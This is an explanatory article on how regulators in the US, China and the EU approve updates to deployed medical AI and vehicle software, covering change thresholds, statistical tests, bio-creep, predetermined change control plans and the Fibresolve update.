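# Regulatory approval of updates to deployed AI systems: safety, delay and trade-offs in medicine and vehicles

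## What it means to approve what a deployed system has learned

Many AI systems change after people have started to use them. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays gathers new images and trains a better version. A carmaker sends new driving software wirelessly (an over-the-air update) to cars built two years earlier. Regulators in much of the world examine such products before they can be sold, and each later version raises the question of approval again, because the product in use is no longer quite the one they examined.

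One option is an approval gate, a rule that a changed version may not take effect until a regulator approves it, although the system or its maker may go on learning in the meantime. A gate can stop bad updates before they reach patients or roads, but it can also delay good ones. The case for any particular gate depends on how often it does each.

### Learning, retraining and release

The approval gate applies only to release, which people often lump together with continual learning and retraining. In continual learning, a system's behavior changes during use, without a separate release. An implanted heart monitor that adjusted itself every night to its wearer's rhythm would be an example. In retraining, the maker collects data, often from devices in the field, and trains a new version on its own computers while hospitals keep running the old one. Release happens when the new version starts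 to produce the outputs that doctors or drivers rely on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drew a similar line in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating, and the update occurs when the new version goes into use. One of its hypothetical cases is a smartphone app that helps dermatologists judge skin lesions. The maker lets a copy of the app learn from real-world images and puts that copy on the market only after tests show that it has become more accurate.

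A model is called locked if it gives the same output for the same input until its maker replaces it. The maker may still retrain it every month, as long as the version in the clinic stays fixed between releases.

Continual learning is harder to subject to approval before release, because there is no release to hold back. Somebody has to create one by freezing a changed version at intervals for testing as a candidate update. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that if each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's own patients, the copies diverge until the same scan gets different results at different hospitals. A regulator would then have to monitor each copy. Federated learning, in which many sites train one shared model without pooling their raw data, could keep the copies identical,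 but it would lose some of the local tuning that made learning on site attractive, and many hospitals could not afford the computing equipment.

### The update problem

In a discussion paper dated April 2, 2019, FDA proposed a framework for regulating AI-driven software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*). At that time FDA had authorized only locked models, and a maker who wanted to change the algorithm would probably have needed a new review. Under the proposal, makers could instead submit a plan of future changes, now called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), with the original application.

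That December, four scholars of law, philosophy and business asked the general question in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019): should a regulator that has found a medical algorithm safe and effective authorize only the version it reviewed, or an algorithm that can keep learning? The literature calls this the update problem. They argued that regulators should not focus on the choice between locked and adaptive systems, because the central risks also affect locked models. Patients change, the relation between symptoms and disease changes, or the model turns out to be unstable. They wanted regulators to monitor systems continuously where doctors use them. This is a strong argument against relying only on review before release, which does nothing about a model that deteriorates without being updated. It is a weaker argument against having such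 review at all, since regulators can also monitor systems after release.

Seven years on, locking is still the norm. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) describes marketed medical AI as "generally locked" after authorization. FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices in this field by June 2026. A 2026 review of AI in gynecologic oncology, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, describes most deployed systems the same way. There is much research on medical agents that improve through their own experience, but *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still classes this ability as an aspiration. So when a medical regulator approves what a deployed system "has learned", it is nearly always judging a version that the maker retrained elsewhere.

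### One update on its way through a gate

In another of FDA's hypothetical cases, software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it on additional data, hoping to catch more cases. The new version catches no more cases than the old one and gives just as many false alarms, but it can sound the alarm 15 minutes before the instability begins, which the old version could not do.

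The maker then freezes the candidate update, so that the version tested is the one that later reaches patients. It classifies the change by comparing it with what the regulator originally authorized and deciding whether it needs permission. If the retraining had only cut false alarms, as the maker had planned and FDA had agreed in advance, the maker could have recorded the change in its own files and gone ahead. But with a 15-minute warning, the alarm predicts a future state instead of detecting a present one, and nobody had reviewed that use. FDA might therefore examine the change before release.

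The maker then gathers evidence using patient records that were not used in training. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) discuss the same alarm example in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, and observe that nurses who hear an alarm long before anything visibly goes wrong may learn to ignore it. A version with better test scores could therefore do worse on the ward, and only a study with real staff would reveal this.

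Besides approving or rejecting an update, the regulator can ask for more data or limit the approval, for example to adults. The maker may release the update to all devices or only some, and may run it alongside the old version for a while. It has to tell users what has changed. A careful maker also prepares a rollback, a return to the earlier version in case the update goes wrong. After release, the maker monitors performance in ordinary use and reports to the regulator, and its findings often lead to the next change.

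### How to read the evidence

A few measures recur in almost every dispute about updates, and a test of AEGIS provides example values for them. AEGIS is software that a maker could use internally to decide what to do with each retrained model. Afdideh and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained the model ten times, on real and deliberately distorted data, and scored every version on the same 4,067 patients. The models and thresholds are illustrations, and no hospital used them.

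Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a model flags. The first sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.723, so out of 1,000 patients with sepsis it would catch 723 and miss 277. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. The sepsis model's specificity was 0.933, so it would raise 67 false alarms for every 1,000 patients without sepsis. Makers can usually increase one measure, while reducing the other, by changing the score that triggers an alarm.

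AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a model's performance over all possible alarm settings. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and the first model got 0.922. AUC is popular because it is a single number, but a single number can hide a serious failure. When the researchers fed the model badly corrupted data in the last round, sensitivity fell to 0.428, meaning that the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases. The AUC fell only to 0.912, so a regulator that looked at AUC alone would have seen almost nothing wrong. The model still ranked patients well, but it rarely raised an alarm at the setting in use.

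New versions are seldom better on every count, so someone has to decide how much loss is tolerable. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old one. The sepsis experiment used a comparable tolerance of 0.015 in sensitivity, or 15 extra missed cases per 1,000. One candidate came in at 0.702:

0.723 − 0.702 = 0.021, which is more than 0.015.

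The software therefore referred the candidate to clinicians. But the candidate had also cut false alarms from 67 to 50 per 1,000, and a hospital with too many alarms might have wanted it. Setting a margin is a medical judgment about which mistakes matter, and *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review from August 2026, describes the regulatory science of setting margins as still at an early stage. AEGIS measures each candidate against a fixed reference to guard against bio-creep, a gradual decline over a series of updates that each look acceptable compared with the one before.

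### From approving everything to correcting afterwards

Regulators can set very different requirements for approval. A strict design requires approval of every change, even a small correction. Gerke and colleagues outline a stricter one, in which a regulator would authorize a system for use in a particular hospital by particular trained users, and would revisit the decision as the hospital changed. They concede that today's regulators lack the means to do this.

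A more common design requires approval only for large changes and leaves the maker to document the rest. FDA's ordinary rules for device software work this way. So do the European Union's. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, they require a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale, for a significant change to an algorithm. Whether a change needs approval then depends on what counts as "significant", and the maker is usually the first to judge.

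When a regulator approves a plan in advance, it reviews the kinds of change allowed and the tests they must pass, and the maker can later release any version that fits the plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) recounts that FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress wrote the power into law. The method works only for changes that somebody has foreseen. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a November 2026 analysis of European plans to adopt the idea, finds that it does not accommodate systems whose learning is open-ended.

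Under a notice rule, the maker only has to tell the regulator about an update, before or after releasing it. The regulator learns what is in use and can step in, but the maker doesn't need its approval to release the update.

The loosest form of regulation lets makers release a product first and has the regulator correct problems later. Road vehicles show most clearly how this differs from prior approval. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority approves the design of a vehicle or component before it may go on the road. A company with a new lane-keeping system submits it for testing, and the approval then covers every car built to that design. The United States uses self-certification, in which the same company declares that its car meets the federal safety standards and starts selling it. The regulator checks afterwards and can press for a recall if it finds a defect. Over-the-air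 updates follow the same approach as the system they are released under.

Medical regulators have begun to consider moving somewhat closer to the American vehicle regulator's approach. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper does not change policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA has offered this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

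### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by letting a harmful update through or by holding a good one back. Hatherley and Sparrow describe several ways the first error can happen. A model can learn a pattern that is real but misleading. One system learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, which would have been dangerous if a hospital had acted on it. A model can also overwrite old knowledge as it learns from new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And an attacker who slips false data into a learning system can corrupt all its later outputs, whereas tricking a locked model corrupts only one. Testing before release can catch such faults if the test data include the patients they would harm.

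The second error is harder to recognize, partly because it is not always obvious that an update is good. In the sepsis experiment, the ninth retraining produced a model with a sensitivity of 0.824 and a specificity of 0.856. If one patient in twenty has sepsis, this model would catch about five more cases per 1,000 patients than the first one, but it would also raise about 73 more false alarms. Blocking the update could lead to avoidable deaths or mainly spare nurses extra work, depending on what a missed case leads to and how staff respond to alarms.

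While an update awaits approval, the conditions in which the old version operates may change, even though its code stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, roads or equipment a model encounters and those in its training data. A sepsis model from one hospital may be used at a second hospital with older patients, and a driving system trained on dry roads may encounter snow. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, list changes in disease prevalence, clinical routines and diagnostic technology among the causes, and warn that performance can decline steadily if nobody monitors it.

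Makers can detect some of this. Afdideh and colleagues compared incoming patient data from two real hospitals. Once batches reached 500 patients, their statistical test flagged every batch from the second hospital, with no false alarms on batches from the first. However, the test detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change in which disease the same symptoms signal. In another round, on artificially distorted data, the candidate update passed its checks just as the version in use set off a safety alarm. A review of the candidate alone would miss that alarm, which is the strongest reason to hurry.

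Some good updates never reach a regulator. Gerke and colleagues expected that makers would often prefer not to update, because a new review costs money and may take a long time, and because proposing an improvement amounts to admitting that the current product has a weakness. When a maker does not apply, there is no refusal on record. The harm from the aging model is also hard to trace, because FDA's database of adverse events collects reports of particular incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one.

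## Which changes to medical AI need a regulator's approval

Makers release many other updates without a regulator's review because the law does not require one. The United States, China and the European Union each give makers a different test for whether a change needs approval. The same retrained model could need a full review in one market and only an entry in the maker's own files in another.

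### The United States

Moderate-risk devices usually reach the American market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or before a major change in its intended use. The maker may not sell the changed version until FDA clears it. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), helps software makers judge whether a change needs a new 510(k).

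Because of the word "could", the maker first assesses what the change might do, for better or worse. If a significant effect is possible, the maker has to apply, even if its tests then go perfectly. If the maker initially decides not to apply, an unexpected test result reopens that decision.

A maker will probably also need a new 510(k) if it changes its software to improve patients' outcomes significantly. A review would check the maker's belief that the new version is better.

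Under the guidance, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity normally needs no application. Neither does one that only restores the device to the specification FDA last cleared, such as a fix for a bug that cut off patients' sample numbers. For any other change, the maker asks whether it creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. If any of these is true, the maker probably has to apply.

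In FDA's examples, similar changes can have different requirements. If new software lets a laboratory analyzer handle 5% more samples by moving them faster, the manufacturer only has to document the change in its own files. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if the analyzer handles 20% more samples because a chemical reaction is shortened, since the shorter reaction could change the results. Splitting an infusion pump's single blockage alarm into two more specific alarms also requires a new 510(k), even though the change is meant to make the pump safer.

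The example closest to AI is an intensive care alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms. The maker improves the detection algorithm, which changes its sensitivity and specificity, and FDA concludes that the maker should apply to FDA. FDA doesn't specify how large those changes must be. Retraining nearly always changes both measures slightly, so on a literal reading makers would need to apply for almost every retrained diagnostic model. Makers can use the word "significantly" to argue otherwise, and FDA concedes that it and the makers sometimes interpret the word differently.

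If the maker decides not to apply, it still has to test the change and document its reasoning. FDA investigators can ask to see those records, but the maker does not send them in, so FDA may not learn of a wrong decision until an inspection or an accident.

The rule is stricter for high-risk devices, which need premarket approval (PMA), a more demanding review of the device's own safety and effectiveness. According to FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval*, the maker must submit a supplement for approval before making "any change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device", even if the effect is not significant. There are exceptions. For example, makers can introduce certain safety improvements before FDA approves them. Supplements vary in size, and the kind required depends mainly on the data needed to show that the changed device is safe and effective, according to FDA's *PMA Supplements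 and Amendments*.

A change to a PMA device that affects neither safety nor effectiveness needs no supplement, but the maker must include it in its periodic reports to FDA. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) reworded the provision that requires this. Minor changes to a 510(k) device, by contrast, can stay in the maker's files.

### China

Liu and Yu explain that China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) divides changes to medical AI into algorithm-driven changes, in which the maker alters the algorithm, and data-driven changes, in which the maker only adds training data. Algorithm-driven changes normally count as major, so the maker must apply to the NMPA. A data-driven change is major only if the model's performance has changed by a statistically significant amount since the last registration. The maker handles minor changes through its own quality management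 system.

Under the NMPA's 2019 review points for deep-learning software that assists medical decisions, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, an algorithm-driven change includes any change to the model's structure, its inputs or outputs, or the software framework it runs on, such as TensorFlow. It also includes retraining that discards the original training data. A 2022 guideline has replaced the review points but keeps the same categories of change.

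That last item could apply to makers who have little choice. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) points out that makers often cannot retrain on all their old data, because privacy law may have required them to give up some of it. In China, training a replacement from scratch after losing the original data would count as a major change, even if the new model performed just like the old one.

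For a maker that still has its data, the Chinese test is more definite than the American one. Suppose the maker of the heart-rhythm alarm retrains it on extra recordings and sensitivity rises slightly. FDA's example suggests the maker would need a new 510(k). In China, the maker compares the new results with those the NMPA approved, and applies for approval only if the difference is statistically significant. A significant difference counts as a major change even if it is an improvement.

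Under the 2019 review points, a major change to high-risk software generally required a new clinical trial only if it substantially changed the software's scope of use. For other major changes, the maker could use a retrospective study of existing patient records.

### The European Union

Two European laws set thresholds for when a change requires a new conformity assessment, but only one of these thresholds applies to medical AI so far. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, an update to an AI device may be a "significant change" that requires a new assessment. For most diagnostic software, this involves a notified body, an independent organization that European governments designate to assess devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety and performance, a requirement similar to the American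 rule for PMA devices.

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) doesn't specify how much a model's accuracy has to change before the change needs approval. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* also finds a lack of guidance on how to keep validating an algorithm that adapts.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. AI devices that need assessment by a notified body generally count as high-risk. The requirements cover data governance, transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy, so an update could be a substantial modification without making the model less accurate. For example, a maker might remove the display of the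 model's confidence score, which would make it harder for doctors to oversee the model.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and González and colleagues treated it as part of a new regime for updates. But its requirements for high-risk devices will not apply until August 2028, because a July 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Digital Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must decide on those limits by August 2, 2027. So a maker updating a device in December 2026 has to consider the MDR's threshold without yet knowing exactly what the AI Act will add.

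The MDR may also change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that includes an exemption for changes the maker has planned in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* forecasts that the reform will not be adopted until 2027 or 2028.

### What a significance test measures

China's rule for data-driven changes relies on statistical significance, which depends on the number of patients tested as well as the size of the change. A large loss of accuracy can therefore count as minor if the maker tests few patients, and a small loss can count as major if it tests many.

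Suppose a maker compares the sensitivity of two versions, p₁ and p₂, on separate groups of n patients who have the disease. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average of the two sensitivities. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Diseased patients per version | Old sensitivity | New sensitivity | Extra missed cases per 1,000 | z | Classification |
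|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 85% | 50 | 1.5 | Minor |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 10 | 2.3 | Major |

The update that misses five times as many extra patients avoids review. With about 340 patients per version instead of 200, the same five-point fall would have counted as major. The 2019 review points set no minimum number of patients for this comparison. A maker that wants to avoid an application therefore has a reason to run a small test, while a careful maker with a large test set may have to apply over a trivial difference.

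The calculation assumes independent samples, meaning that different patients test each version. If the maker runs both versions on the same 200 patients, what matters is how often they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 15 patients whom the old one caught, and catches five whom the old one missed. Sensitivity again falls from 90% to 85%, but the appropriate test, McNemar's, now gives

z = (15 − 5) / √(15 + 5) ≈ 2.2,

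and the change is major. The choice of statistical test can therefore decide whether the NMPA sees the update.

Small groups of patients are the hardest to protect this way. If 20 of the 200 patients in each sample belong to a minority, and sensitivity among them drops from 90% to 70%, z is only about 1.6. González and colleagues criticize American and European rules for leaving such questions open. They want makers to settle before approval which measures count, how to weigh a gain for some patients against a loss for others, how large a change is substantial, and which statistical test to use.

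A rule could also require the maker to prove that any loss of performance is within a non-inferiority margin. A maker with few test patients would struggle to prove this and would have to test more. Another option is to have someone other than the maker run the test. The NMPA has proposed certified "assessment datasets", which Liu and Yu describe as closed to makers and used by independent laboratories. The 2019 review points required each dataset's size to be calculated statistically and each test to use a fixed amount of data. However, makers do not have to use these datasets, and most published review summaries do not state whether they did.

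### Small changes that add up

Bio-creep can occur without any single update crossing the threshold. For example, if a model with 90% sensitivity loses half a percentage point in each of six updates, it will end up missing 30 more of every 1,000 patients who have the condition than the original did.

FDA requires the maker to compare each new version with the device in its most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the previous version, and to apply for a new clearance once the changes together cross the threshold. If the maker makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. China's NMPA similarly uses the performance it approved at the last registration as the baseline.

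A fixed baseline helps only if the test can detect the loss. With 200 patients per version and independent samples, measured sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to about 83% before China's test classified the change as major. The six small updates would probably not require an application. The baseline also moves each time a regulator clears a new version, so decline can accumulate from one approval to the next.

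Regulators may see few of these small updates as they happen. When a later change requires a new 510(k), FDA expects the maker to describe earlier changes that needed no application, if they concern details that the original application covered. FDA doesn't get that history until then. For Europe, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* recommends linking software versions and later changes to each device's record in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. That would make it much easier for outsiders to notice a long run of small updates.

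### Devices built on another company's model

These thresholds work best when the maker knows a change is coming. The American regulation, for instance, covers a device that "is about to be significantly changed or modified". But some medical software may rely on a model that another company runs, such as a large language model accessed over the internet. If that company retrains the model, the device can start giving different answers even though its maker has changed nothing.

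FDA's 2017 guidance covers an older, simpler version of this problem, in which a patient monitor contains another company's blood-oxygen module and the supplier changes the sensor. The new sensor has the same specifications but a new version number, so the monitor's maker has to adjust its software to recognize it. FDA concludes that the maker only needs to document the change. This works because the maker can tell that the part is new and can check that its specifications haven't changed. But a hosted language model might change without a new name, and no short specification describes everything it does.

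FDA also expects makers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, even if the 510(k) does not list them. This is fairly easy for a program installed on the device, but with a hosted model the maker depends on the supplier to keep the version fixed and announce any replacement.

Chinese rules are harder to reconcile with a model that its supplier can change at will. Liu and Yu report that an algorithm in clinical use must be locked. The 2019 review points also required a maker that built on a pre-trained model to summarize how the model's developer had assembled the data and validated the model. A small device company may struggle to get that information from the supplier of a general-purpose model.

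*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, published in November 2026, finds that the planned European reform does not deal with agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and may call on other software as they go. It urges the European Commission to clarify who is responsible for such systems and where the conformity assessment of each part begins and ends. Some of these systems look up medical literature in databases such as PubMed, so a new article could change the advice a doctor receives without any change to the model. It is uncertain whether that counts as a change to the device.

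The same reform could widen the gap by relaxing the rules for devices that hospitals make for their own use. A commercial developer might supply software without going through a conformity assessment if a hospital puts it into service under its own responsibility.

Device makers can partly protect themselves by contract. A maker could pay for access to a fixed version of the model, insist on notice before any replacement, and regularly run its own test cases to catch unannounced changes. It could then test and classify the supplier's new model as it would one of its own updates. But suppliers eventually retire old versions. If that happens before the regulator has approved the replacement, the device maker has to take the product out of use or release a change without approval.

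## Approving a plan of changes in advance

An American maker that can predict how it will update a device can avoid many later applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the first one. Before any update, FDA reviews the maker's method for producing and testing updates, but it does not normally see the finished version before it reaches patients.

### What the statute allows

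In December 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit power to accept such plans. Under the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is "consistent with" an accepted plan. The law applies to all medical devices, not only AI, and plans are optional, as officials explained to manufacturers in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). Makers of high-risk devices could save the most paperwork. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices FDA had approved through the PMA route by the end of 2024, about 32 per device.

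FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak device approved by promising to fix it later. For a 510(k) device, the changed version must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate, the older device to which the maker compared the original. FDA may require the maker to meet performance targets, update the label, and notify people if the device does not work as the plan intended.

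The statute also limits how far declines in performance can spread from one company's product to another's. Suppose FDA clears a scan reader with 90% sensitivity, and updates under its plan lower that to 88%. A competitor using the scan reader as a predicate must compare its own product with the original version, at 90%. Otherwise each new product could be compared with one that had already declined, and bio-creep could occur across a market. The protection ends if the first company submits its updated version in a new 510(k) and FDA clears it, because that version can then serve as a predicate.

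### The parts of a plan

In August 2025, FDA issued its current guidance on change plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As summarized in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance has the same three-part structure, limits and worked examples as the December 2024 version.

One example is software that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems misplaced, the software moves the image up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more models of X-ray machine.

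The plan begins with a description of modifications, in which the maker lists both changes, gives a reason for each, and specifies the performance the changed software must reach. The maker also states how often it expects to release updates, whether they will take effect automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

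The modification protocol comes next and explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four parts, and the first is data management. The maker of the feeding-tube software would explain where it will get new X-rays, who will decide whether each tube is actually misplaced, and how it will keep the test images away from its developers. The test images should generally come from hospitals other than those that supplied the training images. If the maker wants to test several updates on the same images, FDA asks how it will stop the developers from learning too much about them, because a model tuned to those images can pass the test without having improved.

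In the section on retraining, the maker specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new images, a fixed date, or signs of distribution shift.

In the part on performance evaluation, the maker sets the measures, statistical tests and passing scores before it has an update to test. The maker also has to check that a gain on one measure does not come from an unacceptable loss on another. The feeding-tube software could catch every misplaced tube by flagging every image, but that would make the queue useless. FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The first comparison guards against bio-creep, and the second shows whether the update would be worse in some way than the version hospitals now have.

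The last part of the protocol, update procedures, covers how a new version will reach hospitals, what the maker will tell users, how it will monitor the results, and when it would roll the update back. The questions FDA suggests for this part include whether a hospital can decline an update, and whether anyone will tell earlier patients if the new version would give them a meaningfully different result.

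The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker also has to consider the changes together. For example, retraining the model and adding new X-ray machines might each be harmless alone, but the retrained model could do badly on images from the new machines.

### Which changes fit

FDA considers a plan suitable for improving performance through retraining, adding sources or types of input, and adapting a device to a particular group within its existing patient population. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, or general purpose. It should usually also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for.

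| Device | Change that fits the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Feeding-tube software | Catching more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder exams | Spotting abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in some of the children it serves |
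| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Working 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Using data from patients outside the intended population |

The ultrasound example shows how literally FDA reads a plan. The device was already authorized for children, and a plan can cover improvements for a particular group of patients. But the maker had not listed the improvement for children in its plan, so it would have to apply for authorization to make it.

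FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, on schedules ranging from once a year or less often to continuous change during use. American rules therefore do not exclude continual learning. FDA recommends that makers limit what automatic updates can change and discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, if the maker explains which local conditions justify the difference. In one of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies. This could lead to the divergence between hospitals that Hatherley and Sparrow describe. FDA's main answer is that the label available to users should describe changes specific to their site.

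### When an update fails or doesn't fit

If an update misses a passing score, the maker has to record the failure and keep the old version in use. But Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks the update. If the maker traces the problem to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again.

This is reasonable if, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the first test. However, the maker itself investigates the failure, and each repeated test gives the update another chance to pass. An update with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. A regulator should therefore want the plan to define what would justify a second test.

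A change can also fall outside the plan even if the plan lists it. In another version of the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol. FDA would require a new application. If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary thresholds apply, under which some changes need no application.

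A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling a legally "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Revising the plan usually requires a new application, but for some revisions FDA accepts a special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a maker's own device.

As with other changes that need no application, FDA might not discover a violation quickly. The maker summarizes its past updates when it next applies to FDA for something outside the plan, and FDA does not intend to review them again. The arrangement relies heavily on the maker's quality system, its internal procedures for controlling design and production. FDA must reject the plan for a high-risk device if the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rules, and it may withhold clearance of a 510(k) device if violations of those rules could seriously endanger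 health.

### A real update: Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve software reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors must distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases, and sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and accepted a plan of changes at the same time. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the original software with the version IMVARIA developed under this plan. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA.

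Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the outputs of the two models, or uses version 1 alone if the extra information is missing. IMVARIA trained both models on the same group of patients, so the update came from a new design and new inputs rather than new cases. Under China's rules, either the new design or the new inputs would have made the update a major change that needed an application.

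The company tested both versions on data from the same 300 patients at two American medical centers. It had already used this group to validate version 1 in the PUFAIR study. Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis together, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. Of the 300, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

Version 2 had to meet the original device's endpoints of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on each measure, with a margin of ten percentage points.

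| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | +2.0 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Version 2 passes the non-inferiority check because both intervals stay above −10. Fibresolve is meant to read the thin-slice scans, which are more detailed.

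The improvement was small. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, three more than version 1, and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, each version found only 11.8% of the IPF cases, so the extra information did not help with early disease.

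The 30% endpoint may be stricter than the ten-point margin. The margin looks loose for software that finds only 41% of cases, because a true fall to 32% would still count as no worse. To meet the endpoint, the software has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, which would show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 found 34, so an update that found two fewer would have failed if the company applied the endpoint to the whole group.

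The larger weakness is the choice of patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the PUFAIR group is not a new independent validation. The registries and trials behind it collected their cases between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison cannot show how well either version performs with today's scanners and patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how newer data will supplement or replace older data, but this test used no newer data.

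However, running both versions on the same patients makes small differences easier to detect and costs far less than a new clinical study. The paper argues that such an improvement could have taken years to reach patients under the earlier rules, but gives no figure for the time saved in this case.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a pre-approved plan of changes. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 with plans among the 1,016 that FDA had authorized by the end of 2024. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 30 among the 295 that FDA cleared in 2025, or about 10%. Its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that 12 of 86 authorizations in that quarter, or about 14%, referred to a plan.

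The first two counts add up to 45 plans by the end of 2025. By then FDA had authorized 1,430 AI devices, according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About 3% of these devices therefore had a plan, though this figure is rough because the counts come from different researchers. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most makers of AI devices do not use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

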